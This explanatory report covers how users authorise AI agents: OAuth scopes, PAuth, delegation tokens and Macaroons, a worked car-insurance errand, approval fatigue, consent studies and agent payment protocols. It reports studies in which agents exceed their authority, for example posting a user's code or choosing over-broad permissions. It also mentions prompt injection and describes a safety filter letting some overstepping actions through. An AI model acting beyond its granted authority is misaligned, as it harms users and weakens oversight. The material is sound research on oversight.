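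For most bystanders, limiting the data is more practical. To find a free evening, an agent needs to know when a colleague is busy but not why, and calendar services can already share the times without the reasons. The agent can also search for the email about the dinner and leave the rest unopened. Zhang and Xu would deny protection to agents that expose other people's data outside the user's task. Logs need limits too, since a full account of what the agent did may include everything it read. Jenkins and colleagues suggest restricting access to these records by role and keeping routine data for less time than evidence a regulator may need.

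None of these limits amounts to consent, and they don't help when the task requires passing on someone's details. The insurers want the sister's date of birth and driving record, so the agent can't leave them out. But asking her is practical, because she is the only person to ask, the user has her number, and the agent can name the three companies that would receive the information. The agent could send her a short message before filling in the first form. If she refused, the user could ask the insurers for a policy that excludes her as a driver.

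## How specific should a user's permission to an agent be?

An instruction to collect three quotes and buy the cheapest policy under $1,400 doesn't specify which insurers to use, what data they may have or which boxes the agent may tick. The user could add these details to the prompt, but limits are safer in a form that other software can check, such as the credentials an agent presents to a website, though the credentials in common use can express very little of what a user wants.

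### What "read email" allows

Services usually give outside software limited access through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people connect two accounts without giving either company the password to the other. South and colleagues use the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The exchange typically has five steps:

1. The traveller clicks "Connect" in the calendar, which sends the browser to the airline's sign-in page with a list of the permissions the calendar wants.
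2. The traveller signs in on the airline's own page, so the calendar never sees the password.
3. The airline displays the permissions, and the traveller approves or refuses them.
4. After an approval, the airline sends the browser back to the calendar with a one-time code. The calendar exchanges this code for an access token, a digital credential that lets it use the account within set limits.
5. The calendar sends the token with each request, and the airline checks that the token is valid and covers that kind of request.

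In OAuth, permissions are called scopes, and a typical one is "read email". A traveller approves a calendar app's scopes once, and the app can then keep using the traveller's account while the traveller is offline, which was one of OAuth's purposes. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the token that gives the app this access usually works for anyone who holds it. A thief who copies the token therefore gets the same access.

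An agent may use any part of a broad permission, whereas a fixed program leaves most of it unused. Suppose a user lets an expense tracker read email. The permission covers every message, but the tracker's code runs the same search for receipts every day, and a security reviewer can inspect that code. An agent with the same permission decides what to open as it runs. Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent works out its sequence of operations from text that mixes the user's instructions with whatever it has found. An agent looking for last year's car insurance policy might open a letter from a clinic because the letter mentions "coverage". It might also open a message in which a stranger has hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection, and paste the user's mail into a web form.

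Narrower scopes help only up to a point. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify the task's purpose, which documents are relevant, who may receive them or how many times the agent may read them. A token can expire at a set time, but the scope doesn't make it expire when the task is done.

### Naming the party and the amount

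If a user wants an agent to send Bob $100, a bank that relies on scopes can only ask the user to let the agent make transfers in general. The user must approve that or give up on the task. RFC 9396, a later addition to OAuth, lets the agent make a structured request that specifies the action (transfer), the recipient (Bob) and the amount ($100). The bank can show the user those details for approval and refuse a transfer of $101.

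Sharma and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because an errand with ten steps could require ten approvals. Some amounts are also unknown at the start, so nobody can set a fixed limit for "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase" until Citi has reported the balance.

An alternative, PAuth, treats the user's instruction as the permission. Each service receives the instruction and uses a language model once to translate it into a formula for the request the service should expect. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. Any other amount or recipient requires the user's explicit approval.

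In a test with 100 ordinary tasks and 634 altered requests, PAuth accepted all the tasks and blocked all the altered requests, which included changed amounts and skipped conditions. These results depend on instructions that have only one meaning. The design also assumes that users review each task carefully and that every service has a model that can translate the task correctly.

Another drawback of using PAuth for the insurance errand is that each insurer would see the whole instruction, including the $1,400 limit. This would help the user in a dispute over a higher price, but insurers would also learn that the user might pay just under $1,400.

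### From a sentence to a rule

South and colleagues propose a credential made of three tokens. The first identifies the user and the second the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and can specify the agent's goal, its limits and when its authority ends. A website that trusts the issuer can check all three before it lets the agent in.

South and colleagues set an agent's limits by resource rather than by task. Ordinary software can't easily tell whether an action belongs to a task such as "draft a financial report", but it can reliably keep an agent out of a resource such as a folder. They therefore have a language model turn the user's plain words into rules about resources. In their example, the user allows access to directories about "projectAlpha" but not to folders with financial content. The model lists the permitted directories and blocks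 one called "financials2023", and the user corrects and approves the result. Someone who later tricks the agent still can't make it open the blocked folder. However, if a colleague puts a new budget folder inside a permitted directory, the rules may not block it. South and colleagues left it to later work to establish how reliably models translate such instructions.

*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes a similar process. A user tells an agent, "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night." The agent converts this into a proposed rule and sends the signed proposal to the shop's authorization server. The server shows the user an interpretation that begins "Add items under $50 to cart during the Nov 11 promotion". If the user approves, the server registers the rule and issues a token that refers to it, along with a signed record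 of what the user saw. The shop then applies the rule to each of the agent's requests.

The strength of this design is its consent page, which shows the user that "cheap" was interpreted as $50. But the draft's sample rule is looser than the sentence on that page. It permits any transaction of up to $50, doesn't distinguish between adding an item to the cart and paying for it, and doesn't limit the number of items. The sample is only an illustration, but it shows how a user could approve an accurate sentence while the software enforces a different rule.

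The draft is not an adopted standard. Liu and colleagues submitted it as individuals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth specifications and accepts drafts from anyone. Version 02, from March 2026, was due to expire on September 17. In July, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposed carrying the same kind of rule inside RFC 9396 requests. It treats the language model as untrusted, so the model can suggest a rule but can't decide whether a request satisfies it. This is also an individual draft, due to expire on January 7, 2027.

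### Permissions that can only shrink

An agent may hand part of its work to another agent. The user's permission then passes through a series of agents and services, called a delegation chain. Not every agent in the chain needs the full permission. For example, an agent that only collects quotes does not need authority to pay. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, compares two ways to narrow a permission before passing it on.

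In the first, called token exchange, the agent requests a weaker token from the authorization server, which can check that the new permission lies within the old one. This keeps control in one place, but every handover has to wait for the server.

A second method uses tokens such as Macaroons, which an agent can narrow by itself. The issuing service creates a signature, s₀, from a secret key and the token's identifier. To add a restriction, the agent calculates s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "quotes only"), using a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It passes on the restriction and s₁ but keeps s₀. The next agent can add further restrictions in the same way but can't remove this one, because that would require s₀. The service knows the secret key, so it can repeat the calculation and check every restriction. Because agents can narrow tokens and pass them on without telling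 the issuer, these tokens are hard to cancel.

Both methods need a way to decide which of two permissions is smaller, and sometimes neither is. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. An agent that needs to list a user's Google Analytics accounts can use a read-only permission, which covers 73 operations in three services, or an editing permission, which covers 148 operations in two. The read-only permission can't change anything but reaches one more service. Of the tasks Xu constructed from the tables, about 30 percent or slightly more had no single smallest permission at Microsoft, compared with about 3 percent at Google. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission, since the choice depends on which risk worries them more.

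### The insurance errand as a written grant

These tools could turn the user's one-sentence instruction into a short record. This example assumes the sister has agreed to the use of her details.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Get three quotes for a year's car insurance and buy no more than one policy |
| Permitted sites | The websites of Insurers A, B and C |
| Data that may be disclosed | The user's contact details, date of birth, driving record and car; the sister's date of birth and driving record |
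| Price cap | Under $1,400 for twelve months, including taxes and fees |
| Expiry | Friday at 6 p.m. |
| Forbidden acceptances | Marketing calls or texts, data sharing with "partners", paid memberships |
| Fresh approval needed | A deductible above $1,000; any site or data not listed; any answer the agent would have to guess |

The agent first proposes to enter the sister's driving record on Insurer A's quote form. The site and the data are both on the list, so it can do this without asking.

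Insurer B's site won't show a price until someone ticks the "marketing partners" checkbox. Ticking it would serve the agent's purpose, which is to get three quotes, but the record forbids it. The prohibition has to override the purpose, or it would have no effect when the two conflict. The agent should leave the site and tell the user why a quote is missing. The written prohibition also defeats the argument that the agent had actual authority to tick the box because the task required it.

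Finally, the agent proposes to buy Insurer A's policy for $1,310, with a deductible of $2,500. The price is within the cap, but the deductible is above $1,000, so the agent has to stop and get the user's approval. The original instruction would have allowed this purchase.

Some fields are easier to enforce than others. A card issuer can decline a payment above a limit, and the company that runs the agent can block every website except three. Neither control would detect the agent ticking a free checkbox on a permitted site. To prevent that, either the agent's model has to recognize the box, which may say "selected affiliates" instead of "partners", or the insurer has to read the grant and disable the box, which it has little reason to do. The prohibition that would matter most to a consent farm therefore depends the most on the model.

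### Where the translation fails

Some instructions don't set a clear limit. "Don't share anything sensitive" could rule out the driving record, which the insurers need. South and colleagues warn that people use words like "sensitive" differently in different contexts. A model that turns such an instruction into a precise rule has to guess what the user meant, and the rule can then make that guess look like the user's decision.

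A model can also misread a limit that seems exact. US car insurers often quote prices for six months, so an agent might accept a $1,390 quote for a policy that costs $2,780 a year. A $1,400 limit on the card would not stop the first payment. The user could catch the mistake when reviewing the purchase, but South and colleagues acknowledge that people overlook subtle translation errors and that long rules are harder to check.

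Steps that are harmless individually can cause trouble in combination. Suppose the agent pays Insurer A $1,310 and the confirmation page fails to load. Unsure whether the purchase went through, it buys from Insurer C for $1,340. Each payment is under the cap, but the user now has two policies. The record forbids a second purchase, but software can enforce that only if it has logged the first. Disclosure raises a similar problem. An agent may have permission to read the user's email and to fill in a quote form, but not to copy a diagnosis from the email into the form. Zhou and Zhang stress that access to a document doesn't include authority to pass it on. They describe systems that keep a history of the agent's actions and reject dangerous combinations, but someone has to specify which combinations are dangerous.

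The most practical obstacle is that many websites don't offer limited access. An insurer's customer account may put policy documents, payments, claims and cancellation behind one password. As South noted, an agent that operates the site through a browser, as a person would, also bypasses the limits that OAuth places on programs. The company running the agent can add its own restrictions, but the insurer doesn't know about them, so it will accept a cancellation request as readily as a request for a quote.

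### How well do models keep to a scope?

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether agents stay within their instructions. The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and developed them into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. In one task, a user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's code there. The researchers left the forbidden action technically possible in every task, so that only the agent's judgment would prevent it. They ran four models at low and high reasoning effort in three software frameworks, a total of 6,864 runs.

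The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6 percent for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Successful runs included a forbidden action about as often as all runs did, at 19.1 percent.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent of runs) than when the pressure came from malicious text (17.6 percent). Protecting agents against prompt injection would therefore leave many failures in place.

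These figures don't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks from incidents in which an agent had already overstepped. The tasks were also short, and the test counted only forbidden actions specified in advance, so it may have missed others.

Models also have trouble choosing permissions. *FORTIS* (2026) found that they often chose broader capabilities than necessary in email, shopping and file tasks. On another benchmark, ToolPrivBench, models were more likely to choose an unnecessarily powerful tool after a temporary failure, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a test in which leading models withheld access that a task required while granting access that it didn't.

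Results are better when the software chooses from a prepared list. The system in *CAPMAS* (2026) matched synthetic requests with descriptions of 3,176 tools and selected exactly the right set about 91 percent of the time. Xu gave six leading models lists of permissions that were all sufficient, and in 99 percent of 1,708 decisions the models avoided options that contained everything in a smaller option plus something extra. But for 22.1 percent of their choices, another option was at least as safe on all four measures of risk, which included the number of operations and services the permission covered.

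Training may also help with delegation. In a case study in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a trained model divided a land-boundary investigation among three other agents. It gave them access to fewer tools and files than the untrained version did, and the team still finished the task.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a prompt stating exactly what an agent may do is a poor test of the agent's judgment, because the agent can match its actions to the text instead of inferring the boundary. Users have good reason to write their limits down, since the agent then has less to infer.

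### When should the agent stop and ask?

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing the task, and in 21.6 percent of the rest. The researchers did not assign agents to ask or not to ask, so the questions may not have caused the whole difference. Agents consulted the user in fewer than a third of runs. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that models ask less often when carrying out a task than their own judgments suggest they should.

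But each question interrupts the task, and a user who has to approve every page saves little effort by using an agent. Standing rules are meant to avoid this. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested them with 113 people who had no professional software background. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. Some approved each action, some relied on a model to review the actions, and some wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" separately for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

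The rules reduced the number of approval requests from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with individual approval. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under the rules, people had approved 133 when the agent asked. They may not have paid enough attention to those requests, but the rule categories were also too broad to help them much. A rule about "spending money" covers both the insurance policy the user wants and a membership they have never heard of, so choosing "ask" is sensible. A rule that specified a purpose, a seller and an amount would settle more cases in advance, though Yan did not test rules of that kind.

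The easiest way to avoid interruptions is to give the agent broad permission, such as "accept whatever you need to". But the user then doesn't know who will call, which is also the problem with a sweepstakes site's lead form that puts 290 partners behind a link. This remains a problem even though the user may trust the agent far more than the site.

A user should set exact limits on payments, disclosures of personal data and agreements with third parties, because these are harder to undo, and the agent should ask before going beyond those limits. Comparing prices on public pages can do little harm, so a list of approved sites for that part of the errand would mostly get in the way. Under the insurance record, the user would have had two decisions to make: whether to accept the $2,500 deductible, and where to get a third quote after Insurer B required the marketing box to be ticked.

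## Do people understand what they approve?

An agent that asks about a $2,500 deductible protects its user only if the user reads the question. People seldom read what they agree to online, and an agent can send them far more requests than a website does.

### Unread terms and misread banners

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that an average adult would have needed 15 to 17 minutes to read, and 93 percent agreed to them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to pay with their first-born child, but 98 percent of participants missed these clauses. In a follow-up with 500 people aged 50 and over, 83 percent accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney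 or an eyeball, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*.

Skipping such terms can be reasonable, since no court would enforce a claim to someone's child. A more recent experiment used ordinary terms and tested understanding. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) showed each of 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's learning app in one of six designs, then gave them a six-question quiz. Parents who saw the policy as plain text spent a median of ten seconds on it, and 17.4 percent of them got at least five answers right. The best design followed the policy with illustrated slides that explained the main terms. With that design the share was 41.7 percent, though the difference from plain text could be due to chance.

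In three of the designs, parents could consent whatever their quiz score. Of those who failed the quiz, 97.3 percent consented, compared with 96.9 percent of those who passed. Those who failed did not necessarily agree blindly, because the app had shown them the correct answers just before they decided, and they may have found the terms acceptable. But a company that looked only at the consents could not have told which parents had failed.

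People can also misunderstand what their click does. For *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin had US volunteers install a browser extension that varied the cookie banners they saw over a week of ordinary browsing. On a neutral banner, 61 percent of choices were to accept all cookies, and the next most common response was to close the banner without choosing. Most US websites treat closing the banner as acceptance, but 52.2 percent of participants believed it meant refusing cookies.

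### How often users refuse an agent

Much of the evidence about agents comes from programmers. For a long time, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). These rates alone don't show that users were careless, because most commands are routine and someone who read every request would also approve nearly all of them.

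In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and programmers might be more careful when they are. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most requests with an automated filter. Low stakes explain the low overall figure better than the decline within a session, although that decline may partly reflect that people who click quickly got through more requests.

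People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder reported that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom. Experienced users also interrupted it more often when something looked wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Watching an agent may be a better use of attention than approving each action, but a person who sends an agent to buy insurance probably wants to do something else meanwhile.

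Programmers describe themselves as more careful than the testers' results suggest. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 percent said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, found that 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to stop the requests.

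Anthropic reported that Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. The comparison is imprecise, because users may reject a plan only to have it improved. Still, users can judge a plan more easily than a line of code, because the plan describes what the agent will do for them.

### What a clearer screen can do

Some requests don't give even an attentive reader enough information to understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 31 of them, the request showed a command but not what it would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

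*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless because the problem arose several steps earlier. In its main example, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request reveals the breach.

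They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them in breach of the user's instructions, on one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
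| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect, as in "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen the difference from the plain log could be chance. Even on the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests and took twice as long as with the short description. At 33 seconds each, 50 requests a day would take nearly half an hour.

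### The arithmetic of approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them when there are many. Suppose an agent asks a user to approve 50 actions a day, one of which is harmful. If the user catches 5 percent of the harmful actions, they will approve 95 of the 100 that the agent proposes over 100 days.

Now suppose the agent asks about ten actions a day and carries out the other 40 without asking. The user reads each request more carefully, but some harmful actions will be among the 40. The result depends on both changes:

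share of harmful actions stopped = share that the user sees × chance of catching each one

All the inputs below are illustrative, though the 5 and 17 percent are borrowed from Anthropic's testers.

| Requests a day | Harmful actions the user sees, out of 100 | Chance of catching each | Harmful actions that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5% | 95 |
| 10 | 90 | 17% | 85 |
| 10 | 90 | 50% | 55 |
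| 50 | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 10 | 80 | 70% | 44 |

A user who has almost stopped reading requests benefits from nearly any reduction in their number, but the benefit is small unless the user then reads much better. The last two rows describe an unusually careful user, who is slightly worse off with fewer requests because the agent now does 20 harmful things without asking.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation. When the reviewer could tire, asking about every action let more dangerous actions through than asking about only some. That follows largely from the assumption that reviewers tire. Repeated requests don't always change behaviour. Farronato and colleagues showed some participants a cookie banner at most every ten minutes and others at most once an hour, and found no significant difference in their choices. But people may have formed their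 habits with cookie banners years ago, whereas agents' requests are still new to most of them.

### Four ways to ask less

With a standing policy, such as "never agree to marketing calls", the user decides in advance how the agent should answer a type of request. This saves the most interruptions, but people may understand a policy they set once no better than they understand a checkbox. A misunderstood policy also does more damage than a misunderstood checkbox, because it affects every form the agent fills in until the user changes it, not just one.

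Even programmers may approve more than they realize. Anthropic reported that by June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules, and that many of these rules allowed any command that ran through Python. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, though the rule sounds limited to one tool. Some users presumably knew this and accepted the risk, but a person with no technical training is unlikely to see it.

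Feeling in control is not a reliable guide to how well people block overreach either. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules in advance felt just as much in control as those who approved each action, but they blocked less overreach. The people who wrote rules also approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions that the agent asked them about, compared with 40 percent among those who had to approve everything. Yan did not establish why, but people who have already set rules may assume that any action the agent still asks about is probably fine.

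Yan suggests showing people examples of what a rule would cover before they choose it. The system could also propose a narrower rule after repeated approvals, such as always allowing messages to the same recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn against reading too much into repeated approvals, which may reflect tiredness. Proposing a rule is compatible with this warning if the user has to confirm it, though that gives the user one more request to read.

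Another approach is to ask only before steps with serious or irreversible consequences. This fits how people already behave, since 76.6 percent of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But those consequences may not be visible when the agent takes the step. Sending report.csv to an approved auditor looked trivial, and so does ticking a "marketing partners" box, which can lead to months of calls.

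If the user reviews a summary afterwards, the agent can finish without interruption. This works for a draft or a calendar entry, which the user can correct, but if the agent has sent a driving record to an insurer, a later objection can't undo the disclosure. A summary written by the agent may also be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends checking such summaries against raw logs of the agent's actions, and planting known errors to see whether the reviewer notices them.

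People can also tire of reviewing. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied programmers who review code written by AI agents. Over time they approved more of it and wrote 28 percent fewer comments. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most. This suggests fatigue more than a learned confidence in the code, since we would expect reviewers who had learned that the code was good to keep inspecting it as closely.

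The remaining option is to have a second system filter the requests. Claude Code's "auto mode" sends risky-looking actions to a separate AI model. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't get an action approved. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. The filter stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps, including those used by many people who aren't programmers.

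The filter did less well on real cases, missing 17 percent of 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped while trying to help Anthropic's employees. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up some proposed changes, the filter took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

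A filter for dangerous actions also doesn't catch many choices that matter to the user. Joining a hotel's loyalty programme isn't dangerous, so a good filter might let it through every time. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between tiresome manual approvals and automated decisions they could hardly inspect. Li and colleagues presented participants with a case in which an AI model would have approved an action but their own system of limited, reusable permissions would not. All 16 participants preferred the permission system's decision.

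### Better consent, or duties on providers?

One side in this debate wants to repair consent. Ma and colleagues favour a standard called demonstrably informed consent, which requires a company to be able to show that the person understood the important terms. In three of their designs, parents who failed a quiz had to review the material and try again, and those who failed twice could not consent. About two-thirds of the parents who retook the quiz improved their score, but most still failed. In the most demanding design, 43.6 percent of participants called the process a burden, compared with 17.4 percent for plain text.

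A quiz on every website would defeat the purpose of having an agent. If the agent took the quiz instead, it would probably pass, but the user would learn nothing. A quiz makes more sense when a user first connects a bank account or an inbox, because this happens rarely and exposes a great deal.

Farronato and colleagues would reduce the number of decisions instead. They estimate that choosing cookie settings once in the browser would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than the best banners, mostly in time saved. The estimate comes from a model and is based partly on people's hourly wages, but 62.4 percent of participants also said they preferred browser-level controls. An agent could apply such a choice across sites, provided the user understood it when making it.

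The opposing view is that better forms can't solve a problem of scale. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has argued since 2013 that people deal with too many companies to manage their privacy one agreement at a time, and that even a well-informed person can't foresee how separate disclosures will later combine. He has since proposed that the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", so that it would give a company limited permission and impose duties on it, including a duty of loyalty. Agents strengthen the argument about scale. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests and to approve many by reflex.

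Supporters of duties also point out that companies design the forms. Obar argued in ProMarket that companies share the blame for unread terms because they offer buttons that let people join without opening the documents. Fluent's confirmation page was a more extreme case. A company that profits from hasty clicks has little reason to slow people down, so rules that rely on the click favour the company.

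Jenkins and colleagues add that a person who is only nominally "in the loop" isn't overseeing anything. Oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand what is happening, the authority to act, and a procedure for putting things right. A user who sees one line about a file called report.csv doesn't have enough information. EU law already places duties on the firms that build and deploy AI systems, and its revised product liability rules can make a software producer liable for harm without proof of fault. But these duties apply to particular roles, and an agent's task may involve several firms whose roles don't fit the categories.

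Duties also have a weakness, because someone else decides what is good for the user. Even on a neutral banner, about four in ten choices were something other than accepting all cookies, so a single rule either way would have overridden many people. Providers are also poor judges of their own duties. A company that had to compensate users for an agent's mistakes might refuse useful errands, and one that earned commissions might decide that its duty of loyalty required very little.

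The disagreement is partly about whether consent is meant to prevent harm or to let people decide about their own lives. If it is meant to prevent harm, the law should hold the provider responsible, because a provider that can test its software on thousands of dangerous commands is better placed than a tired user to do so. That expertise doesn't help much with people's decisions about their own lives. Legal duties on providers are therefore most useful for agreements that almost nobody would want if asked plainly. For example, a rule could require the agent to leave the "marketing partners" box empty unless the user had asked for the calls, and few users would mind not being consulted. No rule can establish how large a deductible a particular driver can afford, so the agent still has to ask about that, preferably before it seeks many other approvals.

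## What record shows that the user agreed?

A consent record is stored evidence of who agreed to what, when, and based on what information. In US telemarketing, the caller has to prove consent, so companies that buy leads want evidence they can show to a court. Viceroy's data showed that someone had entered a phone number at a certain time, but little else. Response Tree allegedly falsified even the website that some of its leads came from.

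### What a lead certificate shows

TrustedForm (from the software company ActiveProspect) and Jornaya are services that certify leads. A website owner adds a small program to the form page. When a visitor fills in the form, the program documents the session and creates an identifier that accompanies the lead. A buyer can use the identifier to look up the evidence without relying on the seller's spreadsheet.

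According to ActiveProspect's *TCPA consent*, TrustedForm captures a replay of the session and shows when and where the visitor gave consent. The company advises lead buyers to keep the exact consent wording, the web address, the time and the form entries for at least four years, because people can sue up to four years after a call.

A certificate would have shown Lead Pulse Media which page its lead came from. It can also help the person who received the calls. A replay of Fluent's confirmation page, for example, would let a judge see the small grey text and the large green buttons much as the visitor saw them.

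A certificate documents a page, a time and a device, but it doesn't establish who was typing or what they understood. If someone enters a neighbour's number to get past a form, the certificate looks as convincing as if the neighbour had entered it. If the replay shows a visitor reaching the button in four seconds, they probably didn't read the text above it.

ActiveProspect warns that bots can submit real people's details without their consent. Its TrustedForm software therefore checks for signs of automation, such as unnatural scrolling, typing rhythm and mouse movement, and can reject a suspicious lead. It could easily flag a user's own AI agent too. The company's guide treats any lead from a bot as lacking valid consent, although the user may have told the agent to arrange the call. Mouse movements don't show whether the user gave that instruction, and the insurer's website never receives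 it.

### Royal Seas and the mismatched names

A faulty consent record can also become evidence against the company that relied on it. Royal Seas Cruises hired Prospects DM to phone potential customers with a recorded voice and transfer anyone who seemed interested. Prospects was supposed to call only people who had consented through certain websites. John McCurley and Dan Deforest sued Royal Seas over the calls and said they had never consented.

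In January 2021 a district court ruled for Royal Seas without a trial. The court relied mainly on contracts under which the company would buy only leads obtained with consent, according to TCPAWorld's *Miraculous TCPA Win* (2021). The Ninth Circuit partly reversed that decision in *McCurley v. Royal Seas Cruises, Inc* (2022) because Royal Seas had reasons to doubt the leads it was buying.

Some of those reasons came from 560 people who had bought something after a transferred call, so Royal Seas had their real details. The phone number didn't match the consent data from Prospects for 13 percent of them, and the combination of phone number and last name didn't match for 31 percent. McCurley's own number appeared under the name "Jose Fernandez". Royal Seas's employees greeted customers by the first names Prospects had supplied, which was evidence that they knew about the mismatches.

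The call volume was also suspicious. Royal Seas received 2.1 million transferred calls in 18 months. One website about diabetes had supposedly produced 80,081 of them in 2017, which the plaintiffs' expert considered implausible at best.

A company can ratify someone else's conduct by accepting the benefits while ignoring facts that would lead a reasonable person to investigate. The Ninth Circuit held that the evidence could support a finding that Royal Seas ratified the calls in this way, and sent the question back to the lower court. It did not find Royal Seas liable, and its unpublished opinion is not binding precedent.

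The reasoning could still apply to a company that buys leads from a site where AI agents fill in most of the forms. If the company's certificates repeatedly show automated sessions, a contract guaranteeing human consent may not protect it.

### How Google's protocol records a purchase

Lead certificates come from one side of a transaction, but payment companies are now developing records that both sides sign digitally. A digital signature is a code computed from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the document since.

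Four major standards for agent payments appeared within about a year, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026). Google announced one of them, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. By late April 2026 it had donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026).

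Suppose Insurer A supports AP2 and the user is available to approve its $1,310 policy. Under the current version, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes, the purchase would take six steps:

1. The agent assembles the order, and the insurer signs a description of it, called the checkout.
2. The agent drafts two documents. The checkout mandate authorizes this purchase, and the payment mandate authorizes a payment of $1,310 from a particular card. Both contain a hash of the insurer's signed checkout, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character.
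3. An approval screen shows both mandates to the user, who confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. The screen then signs them. It has to run on ordinary software, because someone could trick a language model into misdescribing the order.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the user's wallet or card provider, which checks it and releases a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the insurer, which checks that the order hasn't changed. The insurer's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to the same order.
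6. The insurer and the processor each return a signed receipt.

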